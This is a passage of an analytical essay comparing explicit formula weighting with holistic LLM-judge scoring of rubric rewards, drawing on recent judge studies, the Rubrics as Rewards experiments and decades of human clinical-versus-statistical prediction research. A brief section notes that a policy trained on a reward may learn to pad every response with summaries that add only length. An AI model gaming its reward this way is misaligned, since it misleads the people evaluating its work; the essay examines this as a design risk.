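Editing responses avoids the correlation problem because the researcher controls which criterion changes. The researcher edits a response to meet a criterion it previously failed, has the judge score both versions, and records the difference. Averaging this difference over many responses gives the criterion's average effective weight. Editing two criteria separately and then together measures the interaction between them. Edits unrelated to the rubric, such as replacing a plain phrase with a more elegant one, test whether features outside the rubric affect the score.

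It is difficult to change only one thing in a response. In the bicarbonate example, changing Response A's recommendation from 780 mEq to 150 would satisfy the Essential item about the dose. But it would also satisfy the part of an Important item that asks for an adjusted dose, and the recommendation would no longer match the calculation above it. Any of these effects could raise or lower the score. A separate judge that ruled on every item before and after the edit would catch the changed verdict on the Important item, but it might miss the new inconsistency, which no item mentions.

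A coarse scale also makes small weights hard to measure. If a judge applied the seven-item rubric's weighted sum and rounded the result to an integer from 1 to 10, an Essential item would be worth 1.7 points and the Optional item half a point. Flipping the Optional item would leave the rounded score unchanged about half the time. Measuring that item's weight therefore takes many edited pairs, plus repeated scoring of unchanged responses to see how much the score varies without any edit.

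A cruder method deletes a criterion from the rubric and leaves the response unchanged. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a criterion's contribution as the judge's accuracy on known preferences with the full rubric minus its accuracy without that criterion. This measures the criterion's usefulness more than its weight. If a criterion changes a hundred verdicts, correcting half and making the other half wrong, its contribution is zero despite its large influence. A criterion that repeats another one also has a contribution of zero, because the judge can still apply the remaining copy.

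### How much of a verdict the criteria explain

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, applied the regression to LLM judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer. They prompted the judge to compare the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then consider how much each criterion should count in the domain at hand, and finally give an overall verdict on a five-level scale. The judge gave all six scores in a single reply. The second regression adds squared terms and interactions between pairs of criteria.

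| Judge | R², weighted sum | R², with squares and interactions | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

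No judge's criterion scores fully accounted for its overall verdicts, and the worst judge's scores accounted for almost nothing. Adding interactions in the second regression raised R² by less than 0.04 for every judge. If the judges were marking an answer as bad overall because of one failure, they weren't doing it consistently enough across questions for that regression to detect much of it.

Feuer and colleagues take the unexplained share as evidence that judges deviate from their own rubric. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) adopts the measure and attributes the unexplained variance to factors outside the rubric, which it calls implicit bias. That reading is too strong, because the unexplained variance has at least two other sources.

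The first is weights that change with the question. The prompt included an instruction to reflect on what matters in each domain, so a judge that put correctness first on a math question and style first on a request for a poem would be following it. A regression with one set of weights for all questions would count much of that variation as unexplained.

The second is noise. If two runs of a judge on the same answers correlate at 0.85, 15% of the variance in its verdicts is noise that no rubric could explain. If 26% is unexplained in total, other causes account for only 11%. Feuer and colleagues also recorded "no preference" whenever they couldn't extract a judge's answer, which would add unexplained variance for judges that often broke the required format.

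They found that the unexplained part nearly disappears in the benchmark's final ranking of models, where the criterion scores account for 99.8% of the variance. They see this as a warning that the ranking hides the judges' incoherence. But one would expect roughly the same result if much of the unexplained part were noise that averages out over hundreds of questions. Reinforcement learning also averages out some noise over many prompts, but within any one group the policy learns from individual scores that still contain it.

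The individual weights are even less certain than the unexplained share. Rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93, so the judges barely distinguished, say, completeness from style. If individual judgments are that strongly correlated, the fitted weights for the five criteria mean little. These judges are also old, and the newest ones might follow a rubric more closely.

### Judges that see the same things and weigh them differently

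*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates what a judge perceives in two responses from how it prioritizes what it perceives. For each of 50,013 pairs of responses, 21 LLM judges each chose the better response overall and, in separate calls, compared the pair on each of 87 attributes, such as specificity, empathy and factual accuracy. With each pair shown in both orders, the attribute comparisons alone took 182.7 million calls.

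The judges often agreed on the attributes even when they disagreed on the winner. In one case about a home workout, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which answer was better. All 19 found Response B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight found Response A more insightful. Over the whole dataset, after the researchers excluded two judges with severe position bias, pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. Agreement was lower on two of the attributes that matter most, at 64.2% for factual accuracy and 66.0% for whether the final answer was correct.

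Cao and colleagues then used logistic regression to fit a weight for each attribute from each judge's overall choices. Each judge's weights were nearly the same when fitted on separate halves of the data, with reliabilities between 0.911 and 0.986. Between judges, the weights correlated at only 0.609 on average. Fitting all the judges' choices to one shared set of attribute comparisons, which removes differences in perception, gave a correlation of 0.575. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while Gemma-4-31B put instruction following ahead of correctness.

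So a judge's weights are fairly stable, but switching judges changes them. In reinforcement learning, a team that upgrades its holistic judge may therefore also change which attributes the policy learns to produce, even if the rubric stays the same. Cao and colleagues caution that the weights describe a judge's behavior, not its internal computation, and that a real judge may weigh attributes differently from one query to the next.

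The judges made these overall choices without a rubric. To see what a rubric changes, the researchers tested two ways of using the six attributes that best predicted each dataset's reference labels. For implicit aggregation, they named the attributes in the prompt and let the judge choose a winner. For explicit aggregation with learned weights, they kept the judge's separate comparisons on each attribute and combined them using weights fitted to the labels. In the table, weight alignment is the similarity, out of 100, between the judge's fitted weights and those that best reproduce the labels.

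| Judge | Accuracy, no rubric | Accuracy, six attributes in the prompt | Accuracy, six attributes with fitted weights | Weight alignment, before and after adding the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 58.9 → 54.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 60.5 → 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 51.2 → 71.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 69.9 → 71.9 |

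Fitted weights did better for three judges and made no difference for Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the three Qwen models. The fitted weights had an advantage, though, because they were derived from the labels, while the rubric only listed the six attributes for the judge to consider.

Cao and colleagues conclude that rubrics don't give direct control over a judge's weights. This is right in that nobody can set a weight to 0.7 by writing a prompt. For the smallest judge, accuracy rose while the weights moved further from the target. But for two of the four judges, the rubric moved the weights much closer to the target, so naming a criterion seems to influence how much it counts, though unpredictably. The experiment doesn't test whether a judge would apply a stated weight, because the prompt named the attributes without ranking them.

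### When the labels were removed

An ablation by Gunjal and colleagues comes closer to that test. They trained one policy with the full rubric under implicit aggregation and another with the same items but no importance labels, then compared the two on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts. If the labels helped, the policy trained without them should have scored lower. It scored slightly higher, with 0.376 against 0.372 in the July 2025 version of the paper and 38.8% against 37.2% in a later version.

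The result suggests that a holistic judge doesn't need to be told which criteria matter, at least for this task. It doesn't show that removing labels helps, because a gap of 0.4 or even 1.6 points could easily be chance. Assuming scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.8 points, and differences in random seeds between training runs would add further variation.

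The result also does not show that the judge ignored the labels when it had them, because the ablation measured the trained policies and not the judge's scores. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, might have changed many scores without changing which responses scored higher within their groups. It might also have inferred the same priorities from the items. The published examples use words such as "must", "should" and "may", which convey importance even without a label, and a judge with some medical knowledge can rank a lethal dose as more important than a missing summary.

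The judge may also have followed the labels, but the labels were mediocre. A language model assigned them, while physicians wrote the rubrics that HealthBench uses to score responses. Labels could help only to the extent that they matched the physicians' priorities better than the judge's own weighting did. The ablation can't separate these explanations. Scoring the same set of responses with the labels intact, removed and swapped would come much closer. A judge that follows labels should rank the responses differently when Essential and Optional are swapped.

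The result also does not cover explicit aggregation, where removing the labels would give every item the same weight, with no judge to compensate.

### The case for adaptive weights and the case against

Gunjal and colleagues consider avoiding hand-tuned weights an advantage of implicit aggregation. They say fixed sums offer more control and are easier to interpret, but are difficult to tune and may be "brittle". They leave practitioners to choose between the two based on the application.

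The criticism of hand-set weights has merit. Nobody derived the 0.7 weight for an Important item from evidence about patients, and the Pitfall weight is 0.8 in one version of the paper and 0.9 in another. The same weights also apply to every prompt, and in the bicarbonate example they barely separated the dangerous answer from the safe one.

Critics object that an opaque judge applies standards no one chose. Xie and colleagues argue that criteria left latent in a model's weights lead to inconsistent judgments and make it hard to diagnose why the model prefers a response, whereas people can read and edit a written rubric. Cao and colleagues add that better perception doesn't settle whose standards a judge should follow, and recommend that developers specify how to resolve trade-offs as well as which responses they prefer.

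A written rubric answers only part of this objection. In Xie and colleagues' method, a judge reads the rubric and returns a preference, so the criteria are explicit but the judge still decides their weights. The July 2025 version of *Rubrics as Rewards* claims that rubrics make it possible to audit rewards and trace them to particular criteria, but this is true only of its explicit variant.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the weights should adapt to. Explicit aggregation can already give criteria different weights for different prompts, because each prompt has its own rubric. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes a way to get these weights from a language model without asking for numbers, which models tend to give inconsistently. A weighting model compares two criteria at a time and picks the more important one for the prompt. It makes each comparison in both orders, and if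 the answers conflict, the two criteria count as equal. The results form a matrix of ratios, and the matrix's principal eigenvector gives the weights.

Suppose a safe dose beats both a clear calculation and a short answer, the other two are equal, and each win counts as a ratio of 3 (a figure chosen for illustration). The matrix is then

| | Dose | Calculation | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 1 | 3 | 3 |
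| Calculation | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Brevity | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

and the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Comparing every pair of 30 criteria in both orders would take 870 calls, but only once per rubric, however many responses the policy generates. A language model still chooses the priorities, but a physician could read them and object before training begins.

Weights that adapt to the response are harder to replace, because a judge can decide that an error is disqualifying even if no one thought to include it in the rubric. The argument for a holistic judge is therefore strongest when rubrics are likely to miss serious errors. There is least reason to use one when the rubric is thorough and the judge's priorities are unknown.

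### What an auditor has to work with

With separate calls or joint itemized scoring, the record for each response can contain a verdict and an explanation for every criterion, as in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. If Response A in the bicarbonate example beats Response B, an auditor can find the ambiguous item that decided the result and check the judge's verdict against the text. Anyone can also recompute the rewards from the verdicts, with the same weights or new ones, without calling the judge again. When Cao and colleagues fitted the weights for all 87 attributes to reference labels, average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved.

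An itemized record doesn't show why the judge passed an item. The judge may mark an item "met" because of a halo effect rather than a correct reading, and the record would look the same. But the judge's explanation has to support a narrow claim, such as that the answer mentions the risks, and a reader can check that claim against the response.

RaR's implicit method records only the score. The judge could also be asked to explain it, but an explanation of an overall score is much harder to check. If the judge writes that it gave Response A a 4 mainly because of the dose, an auditor can confirm that the dose is unsafe, but can't tell from the response whether it was the main reason for the score. That depends on what the score would have been with a different dose, which has to be tested with an edited response or a regression. People are often wrong about the weights they use in their own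 judgments, and a language model's account of its weights also needs to be tested.

Written reasoning may still make a judge's verdicts follow more closely from its criterion scores. In the study by Feuer and colleagues, reasoning cut the share of the verdict that those scores left unexplained from about 60% to 52% for QwQ-32B and from nearly 90% to 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. But a large part of most verdicts still didn't follow from the scores, even though every judge was instructed to reflect on the weights first, so it would be a mistake to read those reflections as a record of the weights.

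A compromise that takes little extra compute is to have the judge return item verdicts and an overall score in one reply, use either the weighted sum of the verdicts or the overall score as the reward, and log the difference between the two. Where they disagree sharply, the overall score may reflect a fault that the rubric omits, or it may reflect something irrelevant. A person would have to read those responses to find out which, but they would be a small, well-chosen sample. The overall score wouldn't quite match a purely holistic judge's, since the judge would have written its item verdicts first.

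## What research on human judges says about combining by formula

Psychologists compared overall judgments with formulas long before LLM judges existed. In a typical study, an expert uses several pieces of information about a person, such as test scores and interview ratings, to predict how that person will do in a job or in college. A formula predicts the same outcome from similar information. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, call the expert's method holistic and the formula's method mechanical. Older papers use "clinical" instead of "holistic". Holistic combination corresponds to implicit aggregation, and mechanical combination to explicit aggregation.

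The formula usually matched or beat the expert. The reasons for this carry over to LLM judges only in part.

### The argument for a formula

Experts are good at knowing which features matter and at recognizing them in a particular case. They are worse at combining those features, because they weigh the same feature differently from case to case, while a formula weighs it the same way every time. So the expert should judge the features, and a formula should compute the total.

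*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a 1972 study by Einhorn that separates the skill of coding features from the skill of combining them. Expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. All the patients eventually died, and the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long they survived. But the coded features did predict survival when a regression combined them. Dawes doesn't report how accurate the predictions were, or whether the regression also worked on new patients.

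Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, describes a similar result, but one that was checked on new cases (quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). Skilled readers of case files rated specific factors in initial interviews, and a crude index of those ratings correlated at 0.62 with "movement", a casework term for a client's progress. In a new sample of 47 cases, the correlation was 0.52. When the same readers predicted movement directly from the interviews, their predictions had no validity, and they didn't agree with one another.

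Kuncel and colleagues explain the inconsistency using the lens model, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Researchers regress a judge's predictions on the features, much as Feuer and colleagues did with LLM judges, and regress the real outcomes on the same features. If the judge has no useful insight beyond a weighted sum, then

r_a = G × R_e × R_s

Here r_a is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes. R_e measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcomes, and G measures how closely the judge's average weights reproduce that sum. R_s measures how closely the judge sticks to those average weights from case to case.

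If R_e is 0.6, G is 0.9 and R_s is 0.7, the judge's predictions correlate with the outcomes at 0.38. Applying the judge's own average weights consistently would raise this to 0.54, and using the best weights would raise it only slightly more, to 0.60. Assuming no extra insight seems reasonable for these tasks, since Kuncel and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found such insight contributed little or nothing.

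Researchers tested this by replacing each judge with a model of that judge, which they called bootstrapping. In one study that Dawes describes, 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of psychology students at the University of Illinois from ten measures. A weighted sum fitted to each judge's predictions, without access to the real grades, was more accurate than the judge in all 80 cases. The average correlation with the real grades was 0.33 for the judges and 0.50 for their models, which implies an R_s of about 0.66. Bootstrapping also outperformed 26 of 29 clinical psychologists at distinguishing neurosis from psychosis.

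Telling people which weights to use may not make them consistent. In an informal note from the Brunswik Society (2022), researchers wrote that people judging rapport were apparently unable to deliberately apply a predefined policy. A repeat of the study suggested that men managed it better than women. The note gives no figures, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that people can follow the weights they are given. The same doubt applies to an LLM judge given a list of labels.

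### How large the advantage is

Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he selected them. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the experts' or better. He was cautious about this result because little was known about the experts' skill and some researchers had tested their equations on the same data they used to set the weights.

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a later meta-analysis of studies on health and behavior, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in fewer than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis).

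The meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues covers 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and admissions. The table gives the average correlation with each outcome. Weights fitted to one sample look better there than they really are, so both formula columns include a correction. The stricter correction estimates how well the same weights would predict outcomes in a new sample.

| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, stricter estimate | Holistic |
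|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formula's correlation is more than 50% higher than the experts'. For two outcomes, its advantage disappears under the stricter estimate. The tie on other academic outcomes depends on one sample of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings correlated with later success at 0.74 and the formula at 0.54. Without that sample, the holistic average would fall from 0.46 to about 0.38. Holistic judgment can therefore clearly outperform a formula, but the sample showing this is small.

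Extra information didn't help the experts much. In one of Meehl's studies, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 freshmen at the University of Minnesota by putting two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Counselors had the same two numbers, more test results, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The clerk's predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.70 for women and 0.45 for men. The counselors' predictions correlated at 0.69 and 0.35, and neither difference from the clerk's was significant.

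This weakens the case for letting a holistic judge consider things outside the rubric, without refuting it. An interview may add little to a prediction of a student's grades, but an unsafe dose that no criterion mentions can determine whether a medical answer is good. An earlier review, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), also notes that the studies it covers gave the judge and the formula the same codable information. Those studies therefore didn't test what a judge might gain by noticing something nobody had coded.

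### Why equal weights do nearly as well

Dawes calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are chosen to best predict the outcome, and "improper" if they are set some other way, such as by intuition, by modeling a judge or by making them all equal. A rubric with hand-set weights is therefore an improper linear model. Dawes and a colleague tried 10,000 sets of random weights per task, fixing only whether each feature raised or lowered the score. The random weights did about as well as models of the judges, and equal weights did better than either.

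| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights clearly outperformed equal weights only for the psychiatric diagnoses, which came from a sample of 861 patients. The other tasks had about 100 students each, and weights fitted to small samples partly fit chance. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per feature to outperform equal ones. A rubric with 30 items would therefore need 450 to 600 responses to the same prompt, each with a trustworthy overall grade, so fitting separate weights to each prompt's rubric is rarely practical.

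Equal weights work because different weighted sums of the same features tend to agree. Take two features, X and Y, with the same variance and a correlation of r. One sum is X + 2Y and the other is 2X + Y, so each counts a different feature double. The correlation between the two sums is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

which is 0.80 when the features are uncorrelated. That sounds high, but GRPO compares responses with one another, so it also matters how often the two sums put a pair of responses in a different order. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this share is arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the sums.

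| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between the two sums | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 20% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 33% |

So weights matter most when criteria pull against each other, as completeness and brevity often do. Dawes makes the same exception for negative correlations.

On most items, RaR's weights differ by much less than a factor of two. If the items in the bicarbonate example were independent and had similar pass rates, the sum using its seven weights would correlate at 0.96 with a simple count of satisfied criteria, and about 9% of pairs of responses would change order. This suggests another reason why removing the labels made so little difference to the policy that Gunjal and colleagues trained. Even a judge that followed the labels faithfully might have ranked most responses the same way without them.

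But the average can hide the pairs that matter. With equal weights, the lenient judge in the bicarbonate example credits Response A, the unsafe answer, with four of the seven criteria and Response B with three, so A's lead grows from 0.02 to 0.14. Under the strict reading, B's lead of 0.11 becomes a tie.

In a related objection to Dawes's use of correlations, Remus and Jenicke argued that some mistakes do more harm than others. Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best of several options, so a good ranking is what matters. GRPO also needs a ranking, but one that is good on average can still reward a dangerous answer.

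A weighted sum also requires what Dawes calls conditional monotonicity, which means that raising one feature must never make the predicted outcome worse, whatever the other features are. The effects don't have to be additive. In a laboratory task, experimenters gave ellipses a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for size, eccentricity and grayness. Every term is an interaction, yet an equally weighted sum correlated with the true values at 0.97.

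Some rubrics don't meet this condition. For example, meeting a criterion for clear calculation improves an answer that gives a safe dose, but it may make an answer that gives an unsafe dose worse by making it more persuasive.

One common remedy is to give zero to any response that fails an essential criterion. Dawes's 1972 paper offers a reason for caution. He and Mark Gold started from an all-or-nothing rule that passes a case only if it is high enough on both of two features. As they added measurement error, the best dividing line became smoother and approached the straight line of a weighted sum. So if a judge often misreads an essential item, failing that item probably shouldn't set the whole reward to zero.

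The effect of equal weights also depends on each feature's scale. Dawes standardized every feature before weighting them equally, so that each varied by the same amount. Code that adds up raw yes-or-no verdicts doesn't do this, so items with equal stated weights can still have unequal effective weights.

### Whether the premises hold for LLM judges

None of these studies involved language models, so applying them to LLM judges is mostly inference. Combining by formula also assumes that judges recognize individual features well, since a formula can't correct a wrong verdict. That assumption holds better for some features than for others. The judges in the study by Cao and colleagues agreed on most attributes but much less often on factual accuracy.

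In many of the human studies, the formula's inputs were test scores and grades, which are fixed. An LLM judge's item verdicts can change between runs, so explicit aggregation removes only the inconsistency in how those verdicts are combined.

An LLM judge should also combine criteria more consistently than a person does, so a formula's advantage in repeatability should be smaller. Dawes says that fatigue, headaches, boredom and the strength of the last few applications can all distort human judgments. An LLM judge doesn't get tired, and if each response has its own call, the judge never sees the previous one. A team can also average several runs. Kuncel and colleagues consider the human equivalent, averaging several raters, the most promising way to improve people's predictions.

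But a repeatable judge can still be inconsistent in the sense that matters for R_s. It might treat a wrong dose as decisive in one response and as a minor flaw in the next, then make the same two decisions on every rerun, so averaging runs wouldn't help.

The square root of R² in the regressions by Feuer and colleagues measures the same thing as R_s. It was 0.84 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.68 for QwQ-32B with reasoning, compared with about 0.66 for the Illinois students. The comparison is rough, because weights that changed with the question would lower the LLM judges' figures, while writing the scores and the verdict in one reply probably raised them.

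Cao and colleagues came closest to repeating the human experiments with LLM judges. They replaced each judge's overall choices with a fitted sum of its own attribute comparisons. Accuracy improved, as in the Hodgkin's study, but by much less, because the LLM judges' overall choices were already well above chance. In the test with six attributes, the formula had no advantage over the largest Qwen model. Stronger judges may need the formula less, but four judges are too few to establish that.

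### Grading without an outcome to predict

In the hiring studies, predictions could be checked against the employees' later performance. An open-ended answer usually has no such outcome. Its score can be compared with an expert's grade, but that grade is itself a judgment. If the expert graded holistically, a holistic judge may look better just because it grades the same way.

Teachers face the same problem when they choose between analytic and holistic rubrics. With an analytic rubric, the teacher scores each trait separately, such as organization or grammar, and often adds up the scores. A holistic rubric describes typical work at each level, and the teacher picks the level that fits best. Such a rubric gives more guidance than RaR's implicit prompt, which lists criteria but doesn't describe what a 4 or a 7 looks like. Researchers can measure how well teachers agree even without an outcome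 to check the scores against, but two teachers who add up the same marks can agree closely while both reward the wrong thing.

Dawes argues that a formula is still useful when nobody can measure the outcome, as long as people know which features matter and in which direction. His example is a dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. Policymakers named three considerations: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. The city adopted a bullet with more stopping power than the standard one and a lower risk of injury.

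The choice of weights mattered less here than it may seem. Only eight bullets were not clearly inferior to some other bullet, and any positive weights would have picked one of those eight. Similarly, if one response meets every rubric criterion that another meets and at least one more, a weighted sum with positive weights must rank it higher, though an implicit judge might not. In the bicarbonate example, however, each response meets a criterion that the other doesn't, so the ranking depends on the weights or the judge.

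The chemistry graders in Rao and Callison-Burch's data apparently overrode the formula for a few students they saw as special cases. Dawes warns that admitting an applicant with a low score because of a special talent means rejecting someone with a higher score, who might have turned out to have an equally impressive talent if anyone had looked. GRPO involves a similar tradeoff because it measures each response against its group's average, so raising one response's score lowers the others' standing relative to that average.

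Overrides may not improve accuracy either. In a study of 14 college counselors that Pollock quotes from Meehl, counselors who knew the formula's prediction tended to predict less accurately than the formula, though the result was only borderline significant. This is a reason to log a holistic judge's disagreements with the formula rather than let the judge change the reward.

### Applicants who adapt to the formula

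People also respond to how institutions select them. Kuncel and colleagues describe how law school applicants generally avoided schools for which they were underqualified or overqualified once they knew their chances of admission. But an applicant adjusts a few times at most, while a policy adjusts to its reward over hundreds or thousands of training steps.

This makes it risky to rely on the finding that weights hardly matter. Kuncel and colleagues say that a formula keeps most of its predictive power unless a feature's weight changes from positive to negative, and that nobody has observed such a change in hiring. Training could cause one. A summary might be a sign of a careful answer before training, but once the policy has learned to add a summary to every response, the summary may only add length.

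## The Rubrics as Rewards training comparison

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI introduced the names explicit and implicit aggregation. They trained copies of one model on the same prompts with different rewards. Implicit aggregation did better in both the original study, released in July 2025, and the revised version, published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Research on human judges, by contrast, mostly favors a formula over the judge's overall assessment.

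It is much less clear that the judge outperformed the formula because it weighs criteria better. The two methods differed in several other ways, and the formula did better in a newer experiment on a similar test.

### The design

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. Both date from 2024 and are far weaker than current models. Separate policies were trained on 20,166 medical prompts and 20,625 science prompts. GPT-4o or o3-mini wrote each prompt's rubric from a reference answer. In the medical rubrics, 31% of the items were Essential, 34% Important, 22% Optional and 13% Pitfalls.

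Each run lasted 300 steps, with 16 responses per prompt and a context limit of 3,584 tokens. Only the reward differed between the arms. Three arms used a Likert rating, here a score from 1 to 10.

| Arm | What the judge sees besides the prompt and response | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Likert | Nothing | One rating |
| Reference-Likert | The reference answer | One rating |
| RaR-Predefined | Four generic criteria, the same for every prompt | A yes or no for each, with equal weights |
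| RaR-Explicit | The prompt's own rubric | A yes or no for each item, with weights set by label |
| RaR-Implicit | The prompt's own rubric | One rating |

The July version calls the first arm Simple-Likert. The generic criteria are that the response is factually correct, answers every essential part of the question, is concise and meets the user's practical needs.

Comparing Direct-Likert with RaR-Implicit shows what the rubric adds. Reference-Likert tests whether turning a reference answer into a rubric works better than giving the judge the answer itself.

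Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The July results use HealthBench-1k, a subset of 1,000 conversations. The team tested the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

### The results in July 2025

| Test | Rubric writer | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit's lead, in points |
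|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-1k | o3-mini | 0.256 | 0.311 | 5.5 |
| HealthBench-1k | GPT-4o | 0.298 | 0.319 | 2.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | o3-mini | 0.333 | 0.386 | 5.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-4o | 0.303 | 0.366 | 6.3 |

Implicit aggregation won all four comparisons. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, that would happen about one time in sixteen.

The individual gaps are less certain. On GPQA-Diamond, the scores had standard deviations of up to 0.05 over four runs. If both arms varied that much, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so leads of 5.3 and 6.3 points would be 1.5 to 1.8 standard errors. On HealthBench-1k, assuming again that scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of a difference is about 1.1 points. The lead with o3-mini's rubrics is well beyond that, while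 the lead with GPT-4o's rubrics is a little under two standard errors. This estimate covers only the choice of test prompts, and retraining with new random seeds could move the scores further.

In medicine, switching from o3-mini's rubrics to GPT-4o's raised the explicit policy's HealthBench-1k score by 4.2 points, but the implicit policy's by only 0.8. A formula counts every item at its full weight, even a confusing or trivial one, while a judge giving an overall rating can partly ignore it. The result might therefore mean only that an implicit judge is less affected by a poor rubric, not that it weighs good criteria better. On GPQA-Diamond, however, o3-mini's rubrics were better for both methods, and implicit aggregation led by a similar margin with either model's rubrics.

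In the July version, Gunjal and colleagues took the results as a sign that a judge balances criteria better than fixed weights do. Scale AI went further in its summary of the paper, advising readers to trust "a capable AI judge's nuanced understanding" over a simple formula when tasks are complex.

### What the 31% gain measures

The study's most quoted figures come from the abstract of the ICLR version by Gunjal and colleagues, which reports relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Both gains are over Direct-Likert, in which the judge has no rubric, so they don't measure the difference between explicit and implicit aggregation.

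In the July version, the equivalent gain was 28%, with RaR-Implicit scoring 0.319 and the rating without a rubric scoring 0.249. RaR-Explicit scored 0.298 with the same GPT-4o rubrics, a gain of 20%, so it achieved most of the improvement that RaR-Implicit did. With o3-mini's rubrics, RaR-Explicit gained only 3% over the rating without a rubric, while RaR-Implicit gained 25%.

### The ICLR version

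The later version still ranks RaR-Implicit first overall, but it presents the choice between the two methods as one that depends on the application. The lead also seems to have become smaller. Unofficial online notes on the ICLR paper by Gunjal and colleagues give these scores, in percent:

| Model or arm | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| RaR-Implicit | 31.2 | 37.6 |
| RaR-Explicit | 29.7 | 36.9 |
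| Reference-Likert | 28.9 | 36.5 |
| Direct-Likert | 25.5 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 35.0 |
| RaR-Predefined | 12.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 7.7 | 31.7 |

Going from 25.5 to 31.2 is a gain of 22%, not the 31% in the abstract, so at least one number in the notes is probably wrong or comes from a different test. If the two rubric rows are right, implicit aggregation led by only 1.5 points on HealthBench and 0.7 on GPQA-Diamond.

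A change in the rubrics may explain part of the decline. The ICLR version uses GPT-4o's rubrics for medicine and o3-mini's for science, in each case the model whose rubrics gave the better results in the July version. This leaves out the o3-mini medical rubrics, with which explicit aggregation did badly. The ICLR version also uses the full HealthBench instead of the subset, and ten runs on GPQA-Diamond instead of four. Those ten runs repeat the test with the answer options reordered, so their error bars don't include differences between training runs.

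### Whether the judge really weighed better

The results do not show that a judge combines criteria better than a formula does, because the two arms also differed in at least three other ways.

One is the form of the verdicts. The explicit judge had to answer yes or no on every item, so a response that met half of a compound item earned either all of that item's weight or none. In the bicarbonate example, half credit on one ambiguous item was enough to put the safe answer first. An implicit judge can give partial credit without being told to. But its scale is coarser, with ten possible ratings compared with the 34 different weighted sums that the seven items in that example allow, so more responses in a group of 16 will tie under the implicit judge. If the form of the verdicts hurt explicit aggregation, the loss of partial credit is the more likely reason.

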